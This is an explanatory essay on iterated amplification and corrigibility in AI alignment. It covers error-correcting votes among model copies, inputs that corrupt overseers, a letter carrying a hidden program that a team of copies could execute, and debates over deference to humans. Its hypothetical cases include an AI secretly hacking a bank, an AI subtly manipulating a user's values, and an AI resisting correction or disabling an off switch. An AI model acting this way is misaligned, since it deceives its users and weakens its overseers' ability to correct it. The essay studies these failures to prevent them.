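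a / log r > b / log s.

Christiano thought this condition was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". He added that if reliability amplification works badly, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

### Long tasks with known answers

The best evidence for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with exactly one right move at each step. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A language model working alone can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but its success rate falls to zero with more.

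The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, for each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. For each move, the system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

If a call is right with probability p and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

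1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Meyerson and colleagues report errors in roughly one call in a thousand when the model's responses were short. At that rate, a system without voting would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. If the winning answer had to lead by two votes, the system would make about one mistake, and with a lead of three it would have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake. The lead it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per move.

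The researchers also looked for shared errors. In a trial, they ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But in the full run of a million moves, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than the one or two times, at most, expected if errors were independent. This was the case when the researchers counted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, and a few others had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason.

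For this reason, the system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to salvage them. About one in ten of the long answers was wrong, and discarding both kinds removed some of the shared errors. This works only when confusion affects an answer's length or format. If every copy had learned the same wrong price for steel, the wrong answers would be short and well formatted, and the system would keep them.

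Voting is less useful when it comes late. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns Qwen3-32B, the best model in one comparison, was getting the total right less than half the time.

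Even a constant error rate makes long tasks hard. A model that is right on 99 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9 per cent it has an even chance of completing about 693. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Models made more mistakes when more of the earlier answers were wrong. With a correct record, several very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but they too got worse when the researchers added errors.

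This favours splitting tasks among copies, because each copy can start with a clean record. Removing the earlier history reduced the problem. Training models to reason at length before answering also reduced it, and Qwen3 models that reasoned this way kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. When given many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 and still be right at least 80 per cent of the time, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could handle 432.

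A majority vote on the final totals, however, only slightly changed how many additions a model could handle. Meyerson and colleagues voted after every move, before an error could affect later ones. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the results fit the calculation above, in which voting on every call works much better than voting at the end.

Both experiments used models from 2025 and gave them the plan. They show what voting can do for work such as looking up figures, adding costs or applying a stated rule, where correct answers match exactly. Neither tested anything like H's main jobs, which are to decide how to divide the bridge question and which of two sensible recommendations is better. Meyerson and colleagues took a small step in this direction by having some copies propose ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers and others vote on the proposals. They describe the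 early results as promising, but multiplication still has answers that people can check.

### Inputs that fool every copy

Voting can increase the failure rate on a question that most copies get wrong. If each copy independently has a 60 per cent chance of failing, a majority of three fails 65 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven fails 75 per cent of the time. A model that fails on only one question in a million may still fail on that question every time, and someone may search for it.

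Christiano illustrated the difference between random errors and harmful inputs with copies of himself. On one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to cause destruction. Nine other copies could outvote him, because they would almost certainly not feel the urge that day. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, it would persuade all ten copies. He calls such an input an attack. Other attacks could use a threat or a trick, or exploit a fault in the software that displays the question. A model that imitates a person is likely to inherit the person's weaknesses.

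Security amplification is meant to make attacks harder to find with every round, until nobody can find one. It would remove only the weaknesses that came from the person, so developers would have to deal separately with any that training introduced.

An attack can have a delayed effect. Another participant in the contest imagined someone giving the early assistants slightly distorted ideas about the world, which would matter only many rounds later, when the assistants had become superhuman and would, in his words, "start a communist revolution".

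Christiano thinks security can improve because a team can break a complicated question into simpler ones. Suppose every attack on a single person has at least a certain complexity. If the team can break any question into pieces below that level, no member ever sees an attack.

To make this more precise, he imagined a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random. Let μ(Q) be the probability that the person comes up with question Q. The complexity of Q is then

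k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so the least likely questions are the most complex. Half the time, the person first thinks of some other question and then picks one of its N subquestions. If a subquestion Q′ could come from any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

When each question has 16 subquestions, Q′ is simpler than the question it came from if all the questions it could have come from are together more than 32 times as likely as the actual one. "What does a tonne of steel cost?" easily meets this condition, since it could come from a question about any bridge, ship or factory. "Would a second bridge ruin the boatyard on Mill Lane?" probably doesn't, because its source is too easy to guess. Christiano was sure this was not yet the right definition, but he expected that people could find a better one.

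The argument also works only if the simplest pieces are safe. Christiano proposed to test this by having people write possible attacks. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a year. Because they would be looking for attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people writing random questions would. He concluded that people could check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He felt fairly safe relying on a set of 10⁸ inputs and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between the attacks would begin.

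A participant in the contest doubted that early models could handle the questions that later, more capable models would send them, because nobody could sample those questions in advance. Christiano replied that the team would have to keep splitting an unfamiliar question until the pieces were familiar. He agreed that developers would need a guarantee about questions they couldn't yet sample, and called this pretty hard, though significantly easier than the full problem.

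### Working through pointers

Meta-execution is Christiano's method for working on a large input without showing anyone the whole input. Suppose a resident sends the council a forty-page objection to the bridge. The copy at the top receives only a short message, such as "What should the council do about LETTER, given BUDGET?" The words in capitals are pointers to other messages, which the copy can open or pass on.

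The copy may ask another copy to list the main claims in LETTER. That copy sees pointers to the sections and passes each one to another copy, and the process continues down to single sentences or words. The answers come back as messages that also contain pointers. The top copy might compare CLAIM with ESTIMATE by asking another copy which is larger, without seeing either number. Each copy has a limited budget of operations and must give part of it to any copy it asks for help. Copies can write new messages but can't change existing ones, so they don't need to track who else is relying on a message.

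To show how meta-execution could improve security, Christiano supposed that a model fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. In an ordinary team, an attacker would only have to put the phrase in the input. In meta-execution, each copy of the model might see one word, or a message that says "the sentence made up of WORDS", and the team could work out what the sentence means without any copy reading it. The attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and the copies could make this difficult by varying their wording at random. Reliability amplification would deal with the rare cases where the phrase came up by chance.

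Persuasive but false arguments are harder to handle, because somebody eventually has to judge them. Christiano hoped that the copies could check how they had reached a judgement. One copy would find that a conclusion followed from two premises, and another, without seeing the argument, would check whether that kind of step should persuade anyone. A bad argument would then have to pass that check, a check of that check, and so on. If one could pass every check, security amplification would never remove it. Christiano found it very hard to think of an example, and he wasn't sure that people should call an argument unreasonable if it passed them all.

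### How much an overseer may see

These restrictions change what H does. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) distinguished two kinds of overseer that readers had confused. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible and can take requests in ordinary language. The H who spends 15 minutes on the bridge question is an overseer of this kind. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, limited set and passes everything else along without seeing it.

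The limited set is very small. Saunders equated Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ inputs with arbitrary strings of 5 to 20 lowercase letters, arbitrary phrases of 2 to 7 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 10 to 38 words of typical English. More words of typical English fit because they are more predictable. An overseer restricted to the safe end of the range could therefore read about one short sentence at a time.

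Because there are so few possible inputs, a person could in principle answer each one in advance, and developers could replace the person with a table of the answers. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a team of such tables could do a task should also doubt that a team of low-bandwidth overseers could.

A high-bandwidth overseer has clear advantages. Developers could build some version of the scheme today, and the people in it would use common sense and notice things they couldn't have described in advance. But one corrupted copy could pass the attack on to others, and more copies make it more likely that at least one is corrupted. Saunders took Christiano to believe that a team of such copies would probably become misaligned after some number of rounds.

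Low-bandwidth oversight gives up some of those advantages. A translator relies on a feeling for the whole sentence, and much of that knowledge can't be split up. Christiano accepted that a team would translate French less well if no one saw a whole sentence. After enough rounds, the team might know no French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped it could still learn to use human translators safely. He was more optimistic about images. He played a game three times in which two people argued about what an image showed. They supported each claim with a simpler one until they disagreed about a single pixel, which a judge could check. He thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggested that a team could recognise a cat even if no one saw more than one pixel.

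Saunders thought low-bandwidth oversight no longer counted as learning to reason from people. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason in small pieces, including how to do so corrigibly, and the model would learn from that. He warned readers not to judge the scheme plausible by picturing a high-bandwidth overseer and then gain confidence from Christiano's view that it could work, because Christiano had the low-bandwidth version in mind.

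Wei Dai made a related objection during the contest, that if the team splits tasks finely enough to be safe, it can't match the best systems at translation, and if it splits them less finely, it may not be safe. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular methods of reinforcement learning, and that learning from people who might have been manipulated was a separate problem. He granted that his definition of alignment covered that problem too, and that he should state his aim more carefully.

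### A team that can run any program

In the prize-winning part of his comment, Eric Langlois argued that a team may be unsafe even if every member stays safe. He noted that meta-execution is Turing complete, so copies passing messages can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, given enough time. One pointer could represent a Turing machine's tape and another the position on it. At least one possible team would therefore treat its input as a program and run it.

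A particular team need not behave like that. But Langlois pointed out that systems easily become Turing complete, often without their designers intending it. On one common type of processor, a single instruction that only copies data is enough. Attackers have also made existing programs compute what they wanted without adding any code, by changing the order in which pieces of the program run. He suspected that any team flexible enough to answer general questions would also be Turing complete, and that designers would struggle to prevent it.

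The dispute over Yudkowsky's Turing machine left open where a harmful program would come from. Langlois objects that it can come from the input. The forty-page letter might contain what looks like a table of figures with notes on how to use it. One copy looks up a row, another transcribes an entry, and a third follows a note to the next row. Each does harmless clerical work, but together they run the letter writer's program and produce the recommendation the writer wanted. Limiting how long the team can work wouldn't solve the problem, since a short program can also be harmful.

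Saunders added that dividing the work into small pieces could make this kind of attack harder to stop, so the team as a whole may become less secure even though each member becomes more secure. A copy that sees one row of the table is less able to notice the program than a person who can read the whole letter. Designers might have to accept that the team can run any program and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work.

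Meyerson and colleagues argue that giving agents a narrow view and a limited purpose is a benefit, because it makes them easier to audit and contain and less able to work together to cause harm. That is a reasonable point about agents that might conspire, but the agents in Langlois's example can cause harm without conspiring.

The objection does not prove that such attacks are practical. A team that can run any program does not have to run the ones it reads about. A copy asked to summarise a letter containing a table of instructions can report that the instructions are there without following them. Christiano's suggestion that copies vary their behaviour at random might also help. If an attack needs 1,000 steps to go exactly as planned, and each does so 99 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds about 0.004 per cent of the time.

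However, reliability amplification works against this defence. Voting removes random variation between copies, and in the Towers of Hanoi experiment it let them follow a given procedure for more than a million steps without a mistake. A team that can follow its overseer's procedure this exactly could do the same with an attacker's procedure once an input has introduced it. Designers would need variation that disrupts an attack without disrupting the team's ordinary work, and nobody has shown how to achieve that.

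The replies to Langlois's comment didn't address this point, though Christiano accepted in his account of the method that a group of corrigible members need not be corrigible. He thought that applying reliability and security amplification to groups as well as individuals could probably stop harmful patterns from spreading through a group, but he said he still found this complicated and confusing and that the tools for analysing it were missing.

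He later added a note to his original proposal, saying that he still thought the basic approach to security amplification was plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". Saunders reports that he also saw another possible approach, which was to keep the high-bandwidth overseer and train the final model to behave acceptably even on the worst inputs. The overseer could then remain open to attack, and acceptable behavior would depend mostly on distillation.

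## Whether corrigibility can be learned and kept

Voting among copies and splitting up inputs can protect good behaviour only if the models already have it. Christiano wanted the models to be corrigible. He thought they could learn this without first learning everything people value, and that a roughly corrigible model would tend to become more corrigible. Critics have disputed both claims.

### Why corrigibility might correct itself

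Yudkowsky introduced the concept of corrigibility, and Robert Miles suggested the word. Researchers often used the word only for narrow behaviour, such as leaving an off switch alone. Christiano's June 2017 post *Corrigibility* used it in the broadest possible sense. A corrigible system would keep him informed and able to correct it, help him make better decisions and work out what he wants, help him acquire resources and keep control of them, and make sure that his AI systems kept doing all this.

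He expected this from agents that act on what the overseer, H, wants in the short term. When H presses the off button, H wants the agent to stop, so it stops without anyone having to design a separate incentive for stopping.

An agent might instead share H's long-term values and accept correction only because that serves those values. Christiano considered this fragile. If the agent got those values slightly wrong, H's corrections would conflict with its own values and it would have a reason to resist them. An agent needs to know far less about people's values to predict that they don't want their robot to lie to them. He also argued that it is easier to tell whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a misleading plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive H should be able to predict that H would object.

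The same reasoning led Christiano to expect improvement over time. Most agents would build successors that share their own goals, so a distortion in those goals would persist or get worse. A corrigible agent with a distorted picture of H's preferences still knows that H would like it to be accurate, so the agent would try to build successors that share H's actual preferences. Christiano concluded that corrigible agents lie in a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that they move towards acceptable behaviour even if they start some way from it.

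Invented numbers show how much this would help the induction. Suppose that each round adds 2 units of error to the model's understanding of what H wants. After 50 rounds the error is 100 units. Now suppose that the model and H also remove half of the existing error in every round:

new error = ½ × old error + 2.

If correction halves the existing error in each round and the round then adds 2 units, an error that starts at zero rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and never passes 4. If models stop seeking correction only when the error exceeds 10, the rounds can continue indefinitely. But one bad round that adds 9 units instead of 2 takes the error from about 4 to about 11. The models then stop seeking correction, so the error is no longer reduced.

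On this view, the rounds don't have to preserve anything exactly, as long as none of them causes a large jump. Christiano had earlier described the property to be preserved as being "benign", meaning optimising in accordance with people's preferences. He came to think he should have argued for corrigibility instead, because it lets developers treat failures as separate events and not worry about every slight drift.

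He admitted that the picture was simplified. Some tiny changes to a mind would move it out of the basin, so designers have to build agents in which such changes are unlikely. Learned corrigibility also can't protect a model from failures of the learning process. He thought there was about an even chance that people could state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

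Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* extends the objection about translation to helpfulness. Dai thought a person's sense of how to be helpful might be lost when a team splits a task into small pieces, just as a translator's feeling for a whole sentence might be.

When he tries to be corrigible, he said, he builds a model of the user from everything he knows about the user and about people in general, and uses it to work out what the user's request means. Then he looks for a course of action that balances the request against the user's morals and values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He couldn't write down most of the knowledge and judgement this takes.

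Suppose the council asks for the cheapest way to get more people across the river. Someone who reads the whole request and knows the town understands that the council would not accept a ferry too small for an ambulance. A copy that is given only the question "which of these six prices is lowest?" can't know that. It may not notice that "cheapest" was ambiguous, because recognising an ambiguity often takes a good understanding of the language.

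Dai's dilemma concerns how much of a task the overseer sees. If the overseer sees whole tasks, a manipulative input can corrupt it, and the model then learns from a corrupted overseer. If the overseer sees only small pieces (a "low-bandwidth" overseer), the model learns an overly literal form of helpfulness.

Dai considered whether a much-amplified team could learn what its members lacked from outside sources, as Christiano hoped it could for translation. The team could study books, recordings and people's answers until it understood what it means to help someone and keep them in control. Dai objected that if the small pieces contribute only mechanical work, it is unclear why developers should use amplification for this instead of ordinary machine learning. Dai also objected that the people who answer the team's questions are as open to manipulation as H was, so the team again has to choose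 between large questions that might corrupt them and small ones that leave out what it needs to learn.

### The AI that robs a bank

In reply, William Saunders distinguished two kinds of corrigibility. A system has intent corrigibility if it never deliberately works towards bad outcomes. It has consequence corrigibility if its actions lead to outcomes that people would call corrigible, which also takes skill. He thought the scheme had to guarantee intent corrigibility even in the worst case, but needed consequence corrigibility only on average, as part of general competence. An overseer who sees very little might produce a system with the right intent but too little competence, while one who sees a lot might do the opposite. Saunders didn't know whether letting the overseer see some amount in between would provide enough of both.

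Dai tested the distinction with an example. A user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into the user's bank without anyone noticing, because it doesn't know that the user thinks this is wrong. Dai asked which kind of corrigibility the AI had violated.

Christiano said that the AI was not incorrigible at all. It would be if it had hidden the break-in because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it, or if it had weakened the usual ways for people to find out what it was doing and object. An AI has to go out of its way to do these things, so he thought it much more plausible that developers could prevent them reliably. He gave three goals:

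1. Reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour.
2. Find out whether, and in what sense, this creates a basin of attraction towards good outcomes.
3. Make the system competent enough to be in that basin.

He put the robbery under the third goal. The robbery was a mistake that a competent system would probably avoid, and it was not nearly serious enough to knock a system out of the basin.

Saunders, who was defending the same scheme, classified the robbery as a failure of intent because the AI had optimised a rough model of the user's morals too hard, when it should have known that this often goes wrong and asked first. In his example of a failure of consequences, the user doesn't mind the robbery as long as it doesn't lead to jail, and the AI underestimates the police. The disagreement matters because the worst-case guarantee has to cover every failure of one kind, and two people who knew the scheme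 well classified the same failure differently.

Saunders also offered a partial answer to the dilemma, suggesting that a community of AI researchers could spend a long time preparing instructions for ambiguous cases, so that an overseer who sees only small pieces wouldn't have to spot an ambiguity unaided. Dai replied that the overseers would then be "human transistors" who carry out somebody else's algorithm, and asked why the researchers shouldn't run it on a computer instead.

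Christiano answered that the rounds could make an extremely slow algorithm practical, and that a person who reads small inputs can do much more than a hand-written program. Dai pointed out that under the first answer nobody needs a human overseer. Christiano agreed, and put the chance of that scenario at about 50 per cent, assuming that the scheme works.

### Acting on a guess about someone's values

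A team can introduce incorrigible optimisation by asking an innocent-looking question. Christiano contrasted two questions that a copy might pass on after the team has formed an estimate, V, of the user's values:

- What behaviour is best according to values V?
- Given that my best guess about the user's values is V, what should I do?

Suppose the council wants the bridge either upstream, which would save the boatyard, or downstream, which would save money. A copy is 80 per cent sure that the council prefers to save money. The right site is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking the council reduces the value by 1. If the copy answers the first question, it treats its estimate as settled and chooses to build downstream at once, which is worth 8 on average. If it answers the second, it can ask the council first, which is worth 9.

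Dai said he had assumed that V would include uncertainty, since leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake. Christiano replied that uncertainty isn't enough, because the copy also has to represent that V is meant to be the user's own values. The bridge example suggests why. If the copy becomes 95 per cent sure, building at once is worth 9.5 and asking is still worth 9. A copy that only weighs the odds would stop asking, and it might start to treat the council's power to object as an obstacle. If a copy found itself planning to stop a "meddlesome human" from interfering, Christiano wanted it to notice that this step was bad.

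The team therefore has to take care with every question. In Christiano's example, a copy should ask for the fastest corrigible way to make the user some toast, or for each method along with its advantages and disadvantages, but never only for the fastest way. He expected this to require a larger tree of helpers for the same performance, but hoped it would add little to the size of the distilled model. He thought a team could probably do all its optimisation this way, but he wasn't sure.

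After this exchange, Dai wrote that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. He had thought a corrigible system must understand its user about as well as a person would, since Christiano's list included helping people make better decisions and clarify their preferences. Christiano explained that he meant helping as well as the system can, with no minimum standard. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that does no incorrigible optimisation as a team amplifies it and that gets better at understanding users, spotting ambiguities and making trade-offs. He still called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

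The clarification only partly resolves the dilemma. The fine splitting is acceptable even if it removes what people know about each other, as long as a copy can still recognise an attempt to deceive or disempower the user. That seems achievable for crude attempts, such as disabling an off switch, but a copy that knows little about people might miss subtler influence.

Dai also thought that an AI with a poor model of its user would have to refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant would. He concluded that the scheme might be neither safe nor useful when AI first reaches human level. Christiano replied that such an AI wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, since understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is.

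### Corrigible to whom

After Dai told him that he had overlooked corrigibility, Armstrong wrote his next critique, *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), about subtle influence. He imagined an ageing billionaire who is writing a will and asks a loyal valet for the family photo albums. The valet could influence which grandnephew gets the money by putting flattering pictures of one of them on top. A corrigible valet would pick a representative selection.

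Armstrong then made the case harder. In one version, the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and could be coaxed into admitting it. In another, the billionaire is growing senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then. In a third, he wants to leave everything to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. Almost any answer would fit his vague ideas, and each would give him different values.

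Forbidding crude forms of manipulation that are easy to list, such as threats and lies, would achieve nothing if an AI could convince anyone of anything in one pleasant hour of conversation. Armstrong concluded that people have to define strong corrigibility by its results, by comparing what a person ends up valuing with what they ought to end up valuing. The AI would then have to work out human values, or at least a range of acceptable ones, and could simply pursue those. He still thought weaker versions could make AI advisers safer while people worked on the larger problem.

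Christiano replied that it doesn't matter whether the conversation is pleasant. If he asked the AI what it was trying to achieve and it answered that it wanted him to believe X, he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI would. An AI could carry on only by lying, and it would need more lies to stay consistent under further questioning. A series of such tests should distinguish a corrigible AI from one that is deceiving him elaborately, and few AIs should fall between the two. Armstrong answered that the valet could truthfully say it was helping the billionaire to write his will.

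Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that in most of these cases the valet's motive determined whether the valet was corrigible. Steering the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs because those charities are easier to compare is incorrigible, but mentioning the costs because the billionaire is frugal is not. Ideally the valet would also describe the different ways of presenting the choice and ask which one the billionaire endorses.

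Dai's objection applies even to an AI with good motives. Suppose an honest AI offers to go through the arguments for and against a moral view, but gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument. It answers every question truthfully, and the user still ends up with a mistaken view. If the AI is corrigible to the user as they were before the conversation, the basin of attraction does not pull it back to that person's values. If it is corrigible to the user as they are afterward, its influence on them can move the basin.

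Christiano chose the current user because there would otherwise be no basin of attraction. The error in the earlier example can then shrink in two ways. The model's beliefs about what H wants can become more accurate, or H's wants can change to match what the model already believed. Both changes increase agreement between the model and H, so measuring agreement can't show which one happened.

He didn't claim to solve this. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in ways they would want, leaving them no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He considered moral error a separate, lower-priority problem. He thought that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries had plausibly done more than AI would to shift people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. Dai feared that even small mistakes about how people want their values to change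 could grow into a large drift.

Christiano explained that each copy in the tree should be corrigible to whoever asked it the question, while the finished product should be corrigible to its user. He pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The top-level question would be what the agent should do to be corrigible to that visitor. Dai objected that "corrigible" was an odd word for this, since Google would not let a visitor modify its AI or switch it off. Christiano also said he had become less convinced that corrigibility was the right way to think about how the copies behave towards one another, though he still thought it suited the system's behaviour towards people.

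### A mind that believes 51 is prime

Yudkowsky objected that deference might not survive a large increase in intelligence. He agreed that corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than human value as a whole. But he thought a model would be very unlikely to learn that core from training examples, because deference is an unnatural way for a mind to work.

To explain this, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number. Because 51 is 3 × 17, a mind that can do arithmetic keeps finding evidence against this. To keep the belief, the mind has to act on it even when that leads to losses, and must never learn to work around those losses or decide to repair the fault. Yudkowsky thought such a mind could exist with no other defects, but he didn't expect anyone to produce one by training a system on what people think it would do if 51 were prime. The system might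 give the intended answers at first, then find ways around the false belief as it became more capable.

Yudkowsky thought deference was similar, because almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from it. A person of average intelligence, trained from childhood, might defer to aliens who eat babies. He doubted that the deference would last if that person became far more intelligent, understood exactly how the aliens worked and began to redesign their own mind. A process that looks corrigible over a narrow range of ability could therefore fail over a wider one. He also noted that natural selection shaped people without making them defer to its "goal" of leaving as many descendants as possible.

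Christiano responded by asking whether people can combine agents into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible optimisation. He found this question tricky and could see why someone might think it contained the whole problem. He also asked how much larger a model must be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its task. His scheme didn't depend on corrigibility carrying over from one situation to another.

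The second question turns the dispute about unnatural shapes into one about how much overhead corrigibility adds. Suppose developers could train two models to the same level of ability, but one also had to be corrigible. If the corrigible model had to be 5 per cent larger at every level, the overhead would be small. If it had to be 5 per cent larger in the first round, 50 per cent in the tenth and five times as large in the twentieth, Yudkowsky's comparison would look right. Nobody has measured this. One participant in the discussion expected the overhead to be high, for the same reason that it seems hard to train a model that believes 51 is prime and still does well at everything else.

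The comparison is weak in one respect. A mind that gets better at arithmetic finds more evidence against its false belief about 51, but wanting to help H isn't a false belief, so learning more facts need not count against it. Conflict arises if the mind also wants something else that deference interferes with.

Christiano had already given a related answer in *Corrigibility*. Yudkowsky feared that an AI, once it became more intelligent, would reconsider a simple principle and draw extreme conclusions from it. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, rather than to be a principle it could re-examine, because people would have supervised the individual steps of its reasoning.

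Another critic argued that developers need a clear theory of agency before they can train a corrigible agent. Christiano compared training one to building something that the wind will push. The object doesn't need to contain a definition of wind, and its designer only needs to know enough about wind to make a sail.

### Copying behaviour without the idea behind it

Luca Rade argued that the scheme would fail to produce a corrigible model even if H behaved corrigibly without error, the copies never conspired, and reliability amplification, security amplification and informed oversight all worked.

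Rade's main argument was that training shows the new model what the team did but not why. Suppose H rejects a builder because H remembers that one of their bridges cracked. The training data include the rejection and the documents but not the memory, so the model may infer that H dislikes builders with short contracts. He thought the model would likewise learn corrigibility as a pattern of behaviour without the idea behind it. The pattern could approximate corrigibility very closely and still fail when circumstances changed.

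Voting doesn't correct errors that no copy detects, so each round would preserve the previous model's version of corrigibility and add a little more error. Over many rounds, the models would drift away from the original like a random walk. After 10,000 steps of length 1, a random walk is typically √10,000, or 100, from its start. If a correction removes a tenth of the distance before each step, the typical distance never exceeds about 2.3.

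Rade and Christiano disagree about whether anything would correct the models if they drifted from H's idea of corrigibility. H takes part in every round and could in principle correct errors, but only those H can recognise with the team's help.

Rade added that rules of thumb stop working as the world changes, so a model that has learned only the behaviour will eventually apply it where it does harm. Christiano usually assumed that developers would keep training the model while people used it, which would help with gradual changes. Rade's argument also depended on five difficulties acting together, including a shortage of expert time for training. He did not claim that fewer of them would be enough to cause the failure.

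### Corrigibility as the only goal

If deference breaks down because it conflicts with other goals, one response is to leave the other goals out. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed this in 2024 in a series of posts that begins with *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"). He argued that training for corrigibility as one desirable property among many is probably a mistake, because the other goals give the AI reasons to protect itself. He also thought developers had to aim for corrigibility directly, whereas Christiano expected it to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's short-term preferences.

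*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose only aim is to empower a particular person, the principal, to understand, guide and correct it. In the paper's short stories, an AI that finds the refrigerator open closes the door and tells the principal, because spoiled food can't be recovered and the principal can always open the door again. An AI told to throw away everything in the pantry fails if it gives the tins to a food bank, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's control. An AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust also fails by this standard.

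As the last story shows, a perfectly corrigible AI controlled by a malicious person will do malicious things. Potham and Harms therefore want developers to certify and audit principals, and to add technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal says. These limits would have to come from outside the AI's motives, because otherwise corrigibility would no longer be its only goal.

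They also suggest, much as Christiano did, that corrigibility may reinforce itself. They propose testing this by training models with from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and checking whether corrigibility remains stable as the models grow and as developers continue to train the models' other abilities.

In 2025 Harms withdrew part of his case. He had tried to define the principal's power mathematically, so that an AI could maximise it. In a simplified form, let v and v′ be two sets of values drawn at random, and let f(v′, v) be the outcome that the AI brings about when the principal really has values v′ but acts on values v. The AI's score is the average of

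v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)).

The first term rewards outcomes that suit v, the values the principal acted on. The second was meant as a baseline that measures how well outcomes suit v when the principal acts on different values.

A small example shows what went wrong. Suppose the principal is equally likely to prefer bridges or ferries, and either type of principal values its favourite at 1, the alternative at 0 and a ruined town at −1. An obedient AI always builds whatever the principal's actions indicate. When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel and the score is 0. When they differ, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the score is 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the average score is ½.

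A second AI obeys when the principal's actions don't match their real values and ruins the town when they do. The terms still cancel when v and v′ are the same. When they differ, the first term is 1 and the second is −1, so the difference is 2 and the average score is 1. The second AI therefore scores higher than the first, even though it would usually ruin the town, since people usually act on their real values. Harms noted that no researcher who had read his work seemed to have noticed the problem, and he advised readers not to trust his mathematics.

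He also came to think that the basin of attraction was misleading. It places a nearly corrigible AI close to a perfectly corrigible one, but the two may behave alike and still work very differently. If no neural network of the current kind can be perfectly corrigible, though some come close, the last step would require a completely different kind of AI. A change that large could easily lose what the developers had already achieved. This affects Christiano's argument too, although he wanted to move by many small training steps, and Harms's doubts were mainly about larger redesigns.

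His third correction was about testing. An engineer can adjust a grinding engine until the noise stops, but has to drive the car to learn whether the fault is gone. With a very powerful AI, that test could be fatal. Without a good theory of what to look for, developers might remove the warning signs and leave the faults. Harms was still convinced that corrigibility was the most promising target. He defended that view in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion with Jeremy Gillen, who doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt. Gillen had also persuaded him that the basin metaphor was misleading.

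### A theorem about agents that create other agents

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi proves that an agent design is corrigible under stated assumptions, even when agents create other agents. He uses the definition of corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, which is narrower than Christiano's. Under this definition, the agent must shut down when asked, must not prevent people from pressing the shutdown button or try to get it pressed, must create only agents that also respect shutdown, and must otherwise pursue its normal goal.

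Nayebi first shows that no single reward function can guarantee all this in every environment of a certain kind. One difficulty is that the environment may offer an action that replaces all later rewards with a very high constant, and an agent that simply maximises reward has a strong motive to take it. He therefore gives the agent five separate scores and combines them:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

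U₁ is 1 if the agent waits for a person's approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. U₂ penalises changes to whether the off switch works, U₃ rewards true statements, and U₄ penalises irreversible effects. U₅ measures success at the task and lies between −B and B. The weights have to decrease from α₁ to α₅, with large enough gaps between them.

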